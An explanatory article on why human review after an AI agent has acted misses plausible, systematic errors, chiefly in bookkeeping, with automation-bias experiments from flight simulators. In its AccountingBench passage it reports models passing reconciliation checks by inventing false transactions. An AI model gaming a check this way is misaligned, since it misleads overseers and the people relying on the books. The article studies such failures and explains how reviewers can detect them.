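# Human review after an AI agent has acted: why it misses subtle errors

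## What post-hoc review is and what it has to catch

In post-hoc review, a person checks an AI agent's work after the agent has posted, written or sent it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and changes things outside the conversation, such as records, files or web forms. Agents now post ledger entries, assign codes to medical records, write software and publish documents, and a person often looks at the result only once it is in place.

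A food wholesaler receives a $6,200 bill from a refrigeration contractor, described only as "refrigeration works, rear store". An agent reads the bill and posts it to the repairs account, which takes the whole sum off this year's profit. But the contractor had built a second cold room, so the sum belongs in the equipment account, where the wholesaler would spread the cost over the years it uses the room. On Friday the bookkeeper scrolls through the week's entries. The supplier, date and amount match the bill, debits equal credits, and a refrigeration contractor under repairs looks normal, so the bookkeeper moves on without noticing the error.

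The wholesaler is fictional, but some accounting software already works in this order. Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*, a QuickBooks help page, describes an agent that posts certain transactions by itself, then shows them to the user in a "Posted" tab with an AUTO badge. The page's examples are fairly safe, such as paychecks and bill payments that went through Intuit's own services. Posting these is easier than choosing an account for a vaguely worded bill.

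### When a person can step in

The bookkeeper at the wholesaler could have intervened before the review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, sort software developers' oversight work into a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. The bookkeeper could have set a limit beforehand, such as no posting above $5,000 without a purchase order. The bookkeeper and the agent could have planned the job together and settled how to treat building work. The bookkeeper could also have watched the agent live and stopped it. Another option was prior approval, in which the agent proposes "repairs, $6,200" and waits for a person's consent before posting it.

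Which errors a person can catch depends on what they are asked to approve and when. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves a high-level plan and therefore cannot catch a low-level error in one of its steps. A bookkeeper who agreed to "post this week's supplier bills" did not approve anything specific about the cold room. Approving each entry before it was posted would have put the faulty one in front of the bookkeeper, who might well have approved it anyway on the same screen with the same vague description. The main difference between prior approval and later review is how much work it takes to reject an entry: a click is enough before posting, but afterwards someone has to reverse the entry and perhaps correct a tax return that drew on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases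 where the agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible action.

People can also set limits before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats these limits as a separate mode of oversight from live monitoring and periodic audit. They include tripwires and uncertainty thresholds that determine when the agent must hand a decision back. Such limits help with errors that somebody foresaw or that occur when the agent's confidence is low, but the cold room error might be neither.

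Much of the review is left until after the agent has acted, mostly because agents take so many actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. The paper lists batch review alongside approval checkpoints, monitoring and AI-assisted oversight, and allows developers to relax approval for agents that have proved reliable. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for infocomm and media, wants human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise asks for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. Under rules like these, people approve the few high-impact actions in advance and review routine ones, such as a $6,200 posting to repairs, only afterwards.

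Users move the same way without any rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which seems reasonable, but more of the work still finishes without anyone approving each step.

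### Errors that look normal

A reviewer can see some errors from the output alone, such as a link that leads nowhere, an accounting entry that does not balance, or a program that fails to start. Software can often find these errors before the reviewer does.

A plausible error is a wrong output that breaks no formal rule and looks normal unless someone compares it with outside evidence. The bookkeeper could study the cold-room entry for an hour without finding the error, because it is a mismatch between the entry and the building. The contractor's quotation or a walk to the rear store would reveal it. Whether an error is plausible therefore depends partly on what the reviewer can see. If the quotation were attached to the entry, the same mistake would be fairly easy to spot.

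*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. An agent may call a real tool with the wrong parameters, or misreport what the tool returned, and later steps then build on the mistake. The paper concludes that people must assess agents while the agents are running. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it is better evidence for how errors get missed than for how often.

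Errors can also be random or systematic. A random error is isolated, such as a misread digit on a creased receipt. A systematic error repeats across many items because they were all produced by the same wrong rule or assumption. If the agent's working rule is "refrigeration contractor means repairs", it will book every cold room the wholesaler builds to the wrong account. The usual quick check, comparing an entry with last month's, will then make the error look correct, because last month's entry is wrong in the same way.

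### Counting what a review leaves behind

Three quantities describe how well a review works. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error. The detection rate is the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer finds. Remaining error is the share of all items that are still wrong after review. They are connected by

remaining error = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

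where the error rate is the prevalence before anyone has corrected anything. Suppose the agent posts 1,000 entries in a month and 40 are wrong, a prevalence of 4%. The bookkeeper finds 30 of the 40, a detection rate of 75%. Remaining error is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or ten wrong entries.

The formula holds only if the reviewer checks everything, fixes every error they find and adds no new ones. Reviewers often check only a sample. If the bookkeeper checks a random fifth of the entries with the same 75% detection rate, the review catches 15% of the errors, and 34 of the 40 remain. Reviewers also raise false alarms. If the bookkeeper mistakenly changes just 1% of the 960 correct entries, that adds nearly ten errors, about as many as the full review missed.

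The formula also doesn't show how unevenly the damage can fall. Suppose the 40 errors are unrelated and the bookkeeper has an even chance of catching each. About 20 will remain, but the bookkeeper will almost certainly notice some and become suspicious. Now suppose all 40 come from the one rule about refrigeration contractors, and the bookkeeper judges them all by the same reasoning. The average number remaining is still 20, but the actual number is either 0 or 40. Catching one error can lead the bookkeeper to the rule and so to every entry it affected, but if the bookkeeper misses them all, the ledger stays consistently wrong with no sign of a problem.

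Nobody at the wholesaler knows the detection rate. The bookkeeper knows only the number of errors found, and 30 could mean 30 out of 40 or 30 out of 300. If that number falls, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have tired. To find out which, someone has to redo a sample of entries from the source documents, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the detection rate for planted errors among the figures an organisation should track, alongside approvals per hour and the rate at which reviewers override the agent. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who finds every planted typing mistake may still miss errors like the cold room.

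### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions under which a person's oversight of an AI system reduces risk. The person needs causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention), and intentions that fit the role. A bookkeeper reviewing an agent's work therefore needs evidence that could reveal a fault, enough knowledge to judge it, time, and an outcome that someone can still change.

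Reviewers need evidence first, because nothing else can make up for its absence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong, and a badly designed interface or too short a look can hide those cues. Much of what a reviewer of agents sees is the trace, the agent's record of its steps, explanations and screenshots. A trace can help, but the agent produced it, so if the agent misclassified the cold room bill as a repair, the trace will most likely contain a clear explanation of why it was a repair. In an independent check, the reviewer avoids this problem by working out an answer from the source evidence before seeing the agent's answer. This takes far more work, since the reviewer repeats much of the task.

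A reviewer needs relevant knowledge as well as the right documents. A bookkeeper who has the quotation, for example, still has to know that a new cold room counts as equipment.

Reviewers can easily run short of time because agents produce work faster than people can read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it well. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Time pressure and boredom can both lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In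 an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the bookkeeper passes the cold room because no warning appeared. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong automated output although other available evidence contradicts it, as when the bookkeeper accepts "repairs" with the quotation open on the screen.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to undo what the agent did, which requires both a technical means of reversing it and the authority to do so. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but it judged each action on its own. The wholesaler can easily reverse a ledger entry on the day it is made. Once its bank has seen a profit figure that includes the entry, reversing the entry no longer undoes everything that followed.

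### How far deployed agents depend on people

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the main survey of agents in commercial use, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the systems surveyed, 86 were in production or pilot use. The abstract states that "74% depend primarily on human evaluation", which a reader would naturally take to mean 74% of those 86 systems.

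The 74% figure represents 23 systems, because every question was optional and 31 respondents answered this one. With so few answers, sampling error alone allows anything from about 57% to 86%, and the respondents came largely through events and professional networks. The question's wording is a bigger problem. It asked respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in the quality of the agent's output, so the answers cannot show that a team depended primarily on any one method; 52% also reported using a language model as a judge. The manual options were expert review, checking citations by hand, crowdsourced evaluation and red teaming, in which people probe a system with misleading prompts to expose its weaknesses. A team that red-teamed its agent before launch and never read a live output could therefore be counted in the 74%, as could a team that reads every output. The question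 also did not separate checks before an action from checks after it.

Pan and colleagues also report, from 60 answers, that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before human intervention. The survey question was how many steps can run until the system requires user input, and a user can supply that input by typing the next request without checking anything.

Among the teams interviewed, one has engineers carry out what its agent recommends, which is prior approval. Those that use a model as a judge send low-confidence answers to experts, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This uses expert time sensibly, but it gives the least coverage to errors that look right. For AI agents in insurance, feedback comes late, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

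Anthropic's data cover far more activity, in less detail. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by its customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's model, Claude, made these classifications without access to any review that customers did downstream. The 73% may well exclude much post-hoc review and include involvement that amounts to very little scrutiny.

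In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that staff at the companies building the most advanced models review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These figures cover monitoring for harmful behaviour and exclude engineers' reading of an agent's code before they use it, so they do not measure quality control as a whole.

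They do not contradict the 74% either, because Pan and colleagues counted systems in which people do some checking, while Pistillo and colleagues measured how much of the activity people check. A company whose staff read 50 transcripts out of 50 million could truthfully report that it uses expert review. None of these sources gives a detection rate.

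## Accounting entries: wrong account codes in books that balance

Bookkeepers record every transaction at least twice, a method called double entry. When a bakery pays $900 for flour, the bookkeeper enters a $900 debit in the flour account, showing what the money bought, and a $900 credit in the bank account, showing where it came from. Total debits must equal total credits, so if someone types $900 on one side and $90 on the other, the books don't balance and the software reports an error.

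Each organisation draws up its own list of accounts, called a chart of accounts, and coding a transaction means choosing an account from that list. A cost coded to an expense account, such as repairs, reduces this year's profit by the full amount, while a cost coded to an asset account, such as equipment, reduces profit gradually over the years the asset is used.

To close the books after each month ends, the bookkeeper adds costs not yet billed, reconciles the ledger (compares it with records such as the bank statement and explains every difference) and investigates account totals that have moved unexpectedly. The bookkeeper then locks the month, and managers, lenders and the tax authority rely on the figures.

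### A machine in the repairs account

Suppose a furniture maker buys a $48,000 cutting machine on 1 January from a dealer that also services its older machines, and an agent posts the invoice to repairs. The machine should last five years, so it belongs under equipment, with straight-line depreciation taking a fifth of its cost, $9,600, off profit each year. The agent's entry takes off all $48,000 in the first year, which makes that year's profit $38,400 too low. Profit is then $9,600 too high in each of the next four years, because the books show no depreciation for the machine. The errors cancel out after five years, but by then a bank may have refused a loan because of the first year's profit.

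The usual checks all pass. Debits equal credits because the agent entered $48,000 on both sides. The bank reconciliation works because $48,000 did leave the bank on the recorded date, and a bank statement contains no account codes. The dealer's statement confirms that the furniture maker has paid. The bookkeeper might also compare the equipment account with the company's register of machines, but if the register is compiled from that account, the new machine is missing from both.

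### Right amounts, wrong accounts

Agents seem to make most of their mistakes in the part of the entry that these checks don't cover. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on 118 transactions from seven organisations that hold crypto-assets. Each model received the evidence about the transaction and the organisation's chart of accounts, typically more than 500 accounts long, and had to reconstruct the entry the organisation had posted. On each model's best attempt out of three, the models got 97.8% of the amounts right, but only 56.3% of the accounts that carried the main accounting decision.

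Over all 4,248 attempts, the models chose the wrong deciding account 1,997 times and gave a wrong amount only 198 times. They usually substituted one account for another, so the entry had the right number of lines and still balanced. Some of these errors would do little harm. In at least 924 of the 1,997 cases, the model correctly identified the type of transaction, and often it picked a general account where the organisation used a more specific one. Accounting for crypto-assets is also unusual, so the 56.3% is a poor guide to how often an agent would miscode a routine bill.

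People miscode transactions too. For its report *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, Digits, which sells accounting software, had frontier models and outsourced accountants classify the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and an independent panel of accountants supplied the correct answers. Digits reports that the models did better. It has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the result is plausible. A reviewer may therefore face fewer errors from an agent than from a junior bookkeeper, though the agent's errors may be systematic.

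### When the agent can make the check pass

In 2025, Penrose, a research team in New York, ran AccountingBench, the first well-known test of whether models could close a company's books month after month. It used a year of financial data from one real software company with revenue in the millions, and compared the models' balances with those of certified public accountants. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants' after the first month but later diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before establishing what the source data meant, then had difficulty correcting them, and the errors compounded.

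The models had still passed the reconciliation checks along the way. Penrose, quoted in a discussion thread on frontpage, says a model can pass them by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. Bookkeepers call such an entry a plug. If the ledger shows $10,240 in the bank and the statement shows $10,000, an invented $240 bank charge makes the two agree.

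A plug, an entry invented to make a reconciliation balance, is worse for a reviewer than an open difference, which shows that something is wrong. If the agent invents a $240 charge to close a gap, the reviewer sees a completed reconciliation and has less reason to look further. The reviewer can look for plugs by listing the entries the agent made shortly before a reconciliation passed and asking for the document behind each one.

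AccountingBench covered a single company, and its models are now more than a year old, so the 15% figure is out of date. The checks are still worth running. *FinBalance* (2026), a test in which models turn bundles of documents into journal entries and a balance sheet, compared several ways of helping them. Only forcing the model to take feedback from the ledger substantially improved the balance sheet. Making tools available or changing the prompt had weak effects.

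### Accounting agents in 2026

The broadest recent test is APEX-Accounting, which the AI evaluation company Mercor built with Ramp. Ramp has a direct interest in the subject because it has a product that lets firms deploy agents on whole accounting tasks, described in Accounting Today's *Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms*. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, report results from July on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks and the pass-or-fail criteria for each, and another model graded the work. Its verdicts agreed with human experts' verdicts 97% of the time.

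The nine models tested were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5, Muse Spark 1.1, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM-5.2. Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. Each model tried every task eight times, and none fully completed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts. For 58% of the tasks, no model fully succeeded on any attempt. These figures probably understate how well agents do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Mercor had selected companies whose tasks had been difficult for three earlier models.

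By late November the top score on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* was 71.5%, up from 56.4%. Some of the rise may come from the change of tasks, since the test now has 100 instead of 160. Mercor still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

One of the published tasks puts the agent in the reviewer's position, with an error much like the one involving the $48,000 machine. A law firm had paid $23,500 to contract attorneys for work on a client's case. The firm could recover this money under its agreement with the client, so it belonged in an asset account for client costs, but the books showed it as an expense. The agent had to reconcile the client-cost ledger with the general ledger and find anything in the wrong place.

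Muse Spark 1.1 concluded that the general ledger needed no adjustment because both ledgers showed $0.00 for client costs. They matched only because nobody had ever posted the $23,500 there. The model had retrieved the attorneys' bills but had not opened the addendum that made the costs recoverable. It did identify $2,950 of other costs that carried the wrong label. Benchek and colleagues attribute the main failure to incomplete information gathering and a second to reasoning, since the model treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing, as a person could easily do too.

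Reasoning errors were more common than incomplete searches. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and attributed 59% to 79% of each model's failures to reasoning. In one, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A reviewer who checked only that the agent had attached a document would have missed this error.

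### What a missed error costs

A count of errors gives a mislabelled $20 lunch the same weight as the $48,000 machine. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, count money instead. Their agents review books that somebody else has prepared: a full year of invoices, ledger entries and tax filings for an invented Brazilian company, in which the study's software has planted errors. Each error the agent misses costs what Brazilian law would charge for it. For an error of judgement, such as claiming a tax credit on goods that do not qualify, the formula is

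expected cost = amount × 1.75 × probability that the tax authority acts

where 1.75 stands for the sum itself plus a 75% fine. With the study's middle assumption of a 15% probability, missing a R$40,000 error costs R$10,500. A false alarm costs R$250 for the time someone spends following it up. Missing that one error therefore costs as much as 42 false alarms, so it makes sense for a reviewer of large postings to query many that turn out to be correct.

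The main experiments used Gemini and DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 Flash, several of them small, fast versions. In a November 2026 comparison, the best agent ran on GLM-5.3 Flash and could look at images of scanned documents. With clean scans, its misses and false alarms cost an average of R$5,699 per company. The average was R$108 for a program with no AI model, which read the documents with ordinary text recognition and applied fixed rules. One rule flagged any invoice dated in a different month from the one in which the company recorded it. With badly degraded scans, the program's errors still cost less on average, R$4,937 against R$5,986, but that gap could be due to chance.

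The program had a considerable advantage, because Theodoro and Theodoro wrote its rules knowing what kinds of error they had planted. When they later reworded the errors in ways the rules did not anticipate, the agent did better than the program, but its entire lead came from errors involving a date format that the program could not read. The agent found only 20 of the 45 errors in three categories where the rewording changed the vocabulary. The cheapest arrangement in the later tests used the model only to transcribe the scanned pages and left the checking to the rules.

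Theodoro and Theodoro also withdrew two claims from earlier drafts about the value of letting the agent see the images, because neither held up on a new set of companies. They call the later results exploratory, since a planned safeguard on the scoring failed. The study tested none of the strongest current models, so it cannot show how well an agent could review books. The results suggest that anyone who can describe an error in advance should write a rule for it before relying on a human or AI reviewer.

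### What a random sample finds

A reviewer who cannot check every posting often takes a random sample. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 postings in a year and 50 of them (1%) have the wrong code. The reviewer picks 60 at random and opens the invoice behind each. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so the sample contains at least one error about 45% of the time.

The reviewer then has to recognise the error. If this reviewer recognises 40% of the errors they see, each posting in the sample has a 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4% chance of leading to a discovery. The chance of finding at least one of the 50 errors in the books is then 1 − 0.996⁶⁰, or about 21%.

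| Postings checked | Chance the sample contains an error | Chance the reviewer finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 21% |
| 300 | 95% | 70% |
| 750 | over 99% | 95% |

The 40% is an assumption, and the true rate could well be lower, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. A larger sample helps. A reviewer who checks 750 postings has a good chance of finding at least one mistake, but has to open 15% of the year's invoices. On average, that sample would contain seven or eight errors, and the reviewer would recognise three. The other 47 remain unless one of those three leads the reviewer to them.

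Software can choose a more promising sample by ranking postings from most to least unusual. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five kinds of irregular posting in the real ledgers of four companies and tested nine such programs. In the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three of the programs each averaged 98 planted errors in their top 100. That is far better than random sampling, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of a single kind, postings to an account the company had never used before. An auditor checking that list would find many errors but learn almost nothing about the other four kinds.

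Training a program on the reviewer's verdicts did not solve this. On a separate, artificial ledger with eight kinds of irregularity, feedback raised the number of errors found per 100 reviews from 40 to 68, but the number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The wrong codes in this section would be hard for such programs to find anyway. A $48,000 repair might stand out for its size, but a $3,000 purchase from a familiar dealer, posted to a busy repairs account, has little unusual about it.

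### Grouping the entries and comparing totals

Suppose now that all 50 errors involve one dealer, which sells the furniture maker small machines at about $3,000 each, and the agent posts every machine to repairs. A random sample of 60 entries still has a 45% chance of including at least one of these errors. But the 50 invoices look alike, and a reviewer who doesn't realise that the dealer sells machines will probably accept any that appear in the sample. If there is a 40% chance that the reviewer knows this, the chance of discovering the problem is 0.45 × 0.40, or 18%.

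Grouping the postings by supplier and account raises the chance of discovery from 18% to at least 40%. If the company has 300 suppliers, the 5,000 postings shrink to a few hundred lines, and the reviewer can read them all. One line shows 50 postings from a machine dealer under repairs, $150,000 in total, and the reviewer is certain to see it. The chance of discovery may well be higher than 40%, because 50 repairs from one dealer look odder than a single one. After opening a few of the invoices and understanding the mistake, the reviewer can correct all 50 postings together.

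Comparing account totals with last year's can reveal the same mistake without anyone looking at suppliers. If repairs normally cost $200,000 a year, the extra $150,000 takes them to $350,000, a rise of 75%. The equipment account shows hardly any purchases in a year when the workshop got many new machines. The comparison works less well for small sums. Fifty purchases of $60 would add only 1.5% to repairs, too little to notice, although an error of that size also matters less.

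Both methods become much weaker if last year's books contain the same mistake. Repairs would have been $350,000 last year too, so the total would look stable. The grouped list would show the dealer under repairs in both years, and a reviewer who goes by precedent would take that as confirmation. The agent may have learned the code from those books. In Accounting Today's *Humans*, Montgomery of the accounting firm Armanino warns that AI trained on inconsistent data or outdated coding logic can repeat past mistakes at scale, and recommends independent verification before anything reaches the ledger.

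Tests of accounting agents can have the same weakness. Khattab and colleagues treat the entry each organisation posted as the correct answer, and they give the models the history of similar transactions. They acknowledge that nobody audited those entries. If an organisation had miscoded a recurring payment for years, a model that chose the correct code would be marked wrong.

The reviewer therefore needs evidence that does not come from the ledger, such as delivery notes, the insurer's list of machines or a walk around the workshop. Any of these would show 50 machines that the equipment account lacks. Grouping can still help if the reviewer checks what the dealer sells rather than which account its invoices were coded to last year.

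### Accountants who work with AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT have the best field evidence that accountants can use AI to assign account codes without lowering the quality of their work. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. The study appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026, but its data are from 2025 and earlier. Accountants who used AI closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner and spent less of their time on data entry.

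The study found that quality improved by its own measures. According to the passages quoted in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post, these were the number of different accounts in use, which rose by 12%, and the speed of the close. More accounts can make a report more informative, but not more accurate. If the software had put the cutting machine under "repairs, workshop 2" instead of "repairs", the books would have been more detailed, but the machine would still have been in the wrong account.

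Firms had also chosen whether to use AI, and well-run firms may have adopted it sooner. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), which registers a randomised experiment to address it. In the pilot, accountants randomly assigned AI assistance chose accounts faster and more accurately. This is stronger evidence because it measures correct coding directly. But the pilot compares accountants with and without AI, so it cannot show how many of the AI's mistakes the accountants caught.

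The software in the study gave each suggested code a confidence score. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions even when the software had flagged them as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, add that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions.

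Experience did not remove the problem entirely. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes the researchers' concern that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even for uncertain transactions, perhaps partly because seeing a proposed code first makes it harder to think of a different one. These accountants were judging suggestions as they worked, whereas someone reviewing an agent's postings a month later has less of the transaction in mind and may never see the score.

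### Errors the system is confident about

A confidence score helps a reviewer decide where to look first. Suppose the agent is 99.5% confident in 4,000 of its 5,000 postings and 97% confident in the other 1,000, and that both figures are accurate on average. The first group then contains 20 errors and the second 30. A reviewer who checks the 1,000 less certain postings and recognises 40% of the errors finds 12. Checking 1,000 postings at random would find about four.

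But this reviewer never sees the 20 errors in the confident group, so even a perfect reviewer would leave them all in the books. Raising the threshold would bring some of them into the review, along with a great many correct postings.

Those 20 could also all be the same mistake. *Learning from Accountants (2026)*, an essay by a Northeastern University researcher who works with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, explains why good average accuracy doesn't rule this out. A score of 90% means that the prediction would be right in nine out of ten comparable cases, but invoices differ in many ways, and there is no single way to decide which ones are comparable. In the example, the agent could be right about all 3,980 other postings in the confident group and wrong about all 20 invoices from the machine dealer. Its 99.5% would still be accurate for the group as a whole, but it would mislead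 anyone who applied it to the dealer's invoices.

A reviewer can't rely on the score to reveal such an error, because the system that made the error also produced the score. If every past invoice from the dealer is coded to repairs, that history supports high confidence in coding the next one the same way. A reviewer can independently check a small random sample of the high-confidence postings. Another safeguard is a fixed rule that sends, for example, every repairs posting above $2,500 to a person, whatever its score. That rule would have flagged the $48,000 machine and the dealer's $3,000 ones, but the person would still have to read the invoices properly.

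*Learning from Accountants* also suggests showing the reviewer a similar invoice that somebody coded differently. Next to the dealer's invoice, the software might display one from another supplier for the same model of machine, posted to equipment. The reviewer would have to work out why the two differ. The essay describes finding such counterexamples reliably as an open research problem, and the method needs at least one correctly coded machine in the books.

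## Flight simulators and medical images: relying on the automated answer

Unlike the researchers who studied accountants in the field, laboratory researchers can count how many of the software's mistakes people catch, because they plant the mistakes themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this with a simple flight simulator in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), still one of the best-known experiments on automation bias.

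### A flight task with an imperfect aid

Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA that covers the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all.

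Half the students had only the gauges and map. The other half also had an automated aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended a response. For six of the 100 events the aid gave no message, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

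Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. People often quote these two figures for automation bias, but they cover only six of the 100 events. A student who pressed the wrong button still counted as having noticed the event. Students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

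The students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If they had kept trusting the aid to the same degree, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on roughly a fifth of events. Less Clicks, a newsletter about business automation, concludes from the 41% and 3% figures that people became measurably worse at catching errors, which is true of the six unannounced events but doesn't reflect the overall result.

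### Which remedies reduced the errors

In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students flew a shorter version of the task, alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, one group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, another that they must, and a third also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

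Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Commission errors fell only in the group that had learned about the two kinds of error, to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Neither the "Verify" label nor the second person had a detectable effect, although the second person also had multiplication problems to work through. An organisation therefore can't assume that adding a second reviewer, or a banner asking people to check the agent's work, will raise the detection rate.

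Accountability worked better, at least with students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups showed less automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they held professional pilots accountable in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

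The pilots' accounts of their own checking were also unreliable. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues add that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that were absent. A reviewer who ticks "checked against source document" may also sincerely but wrongly believe that they made the check.

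### Why people stop looking

A student without the aid has to keep glancing at the gauges, because nothing else shows when one has gone into the red. With the aid, waiting for a message takes less effort and works 94% of the time, so the student gradually comes to rely on the messages instead of glancing at the gauges. When no message comes, the student has no other reason to look. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger test of the same idea, a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

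When an aid has a good record, checking it again seems less worthwhile, and people who check less often see fewer of the failures that would have made them more careful. Yet the students in the flight task followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Doubt helped somewhat, as students with higher estimates of how often the aid gave wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44).

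People can also feel that they share responsibility with the aid. They tend to put in less effort as part of a group, and Skitka suggests that they treat the computer as another member of the team. In the first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility off them made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But only 39 students answered these questions, and they did so after the task, when those who had relied on the aid might naturally say that it had taken responsibility off them. Adding a second person also did not change the error rates, so shared responsibility is the least certain of the three causes.

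Psychologists also use "complacency" for something close to automation bias. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey use it for poor monitoring, in which an operator with several tasks watches an automated process too little and misses its failures. For example, a bookkeeper might stop opening the list of posted entries because the agent has been right for months. They use "automation bias" for decisions in which an aid offers a warning or an answer, as when a bookkeeper opens an entry, sees "repairs" and accepts it as the answer. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap, since both depend on where people direct their attention, and that both affect experts as well as novices.

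People can make commission errors because they never look at the contradictory evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in but discount it. Putting a contractor's quotation next to the ledger entry would help a bookkeeper who had never opened the quotation much more than one who had read "new cold room" and assumed that the agent must have had a reason.

### When relying on the aid is reasonable

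It would be unfair to call all of this a mistake. Nobody can check everything, and if a system is usually right, relying on it may be the best use of limited time. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × cost of leaving it > cost of the check

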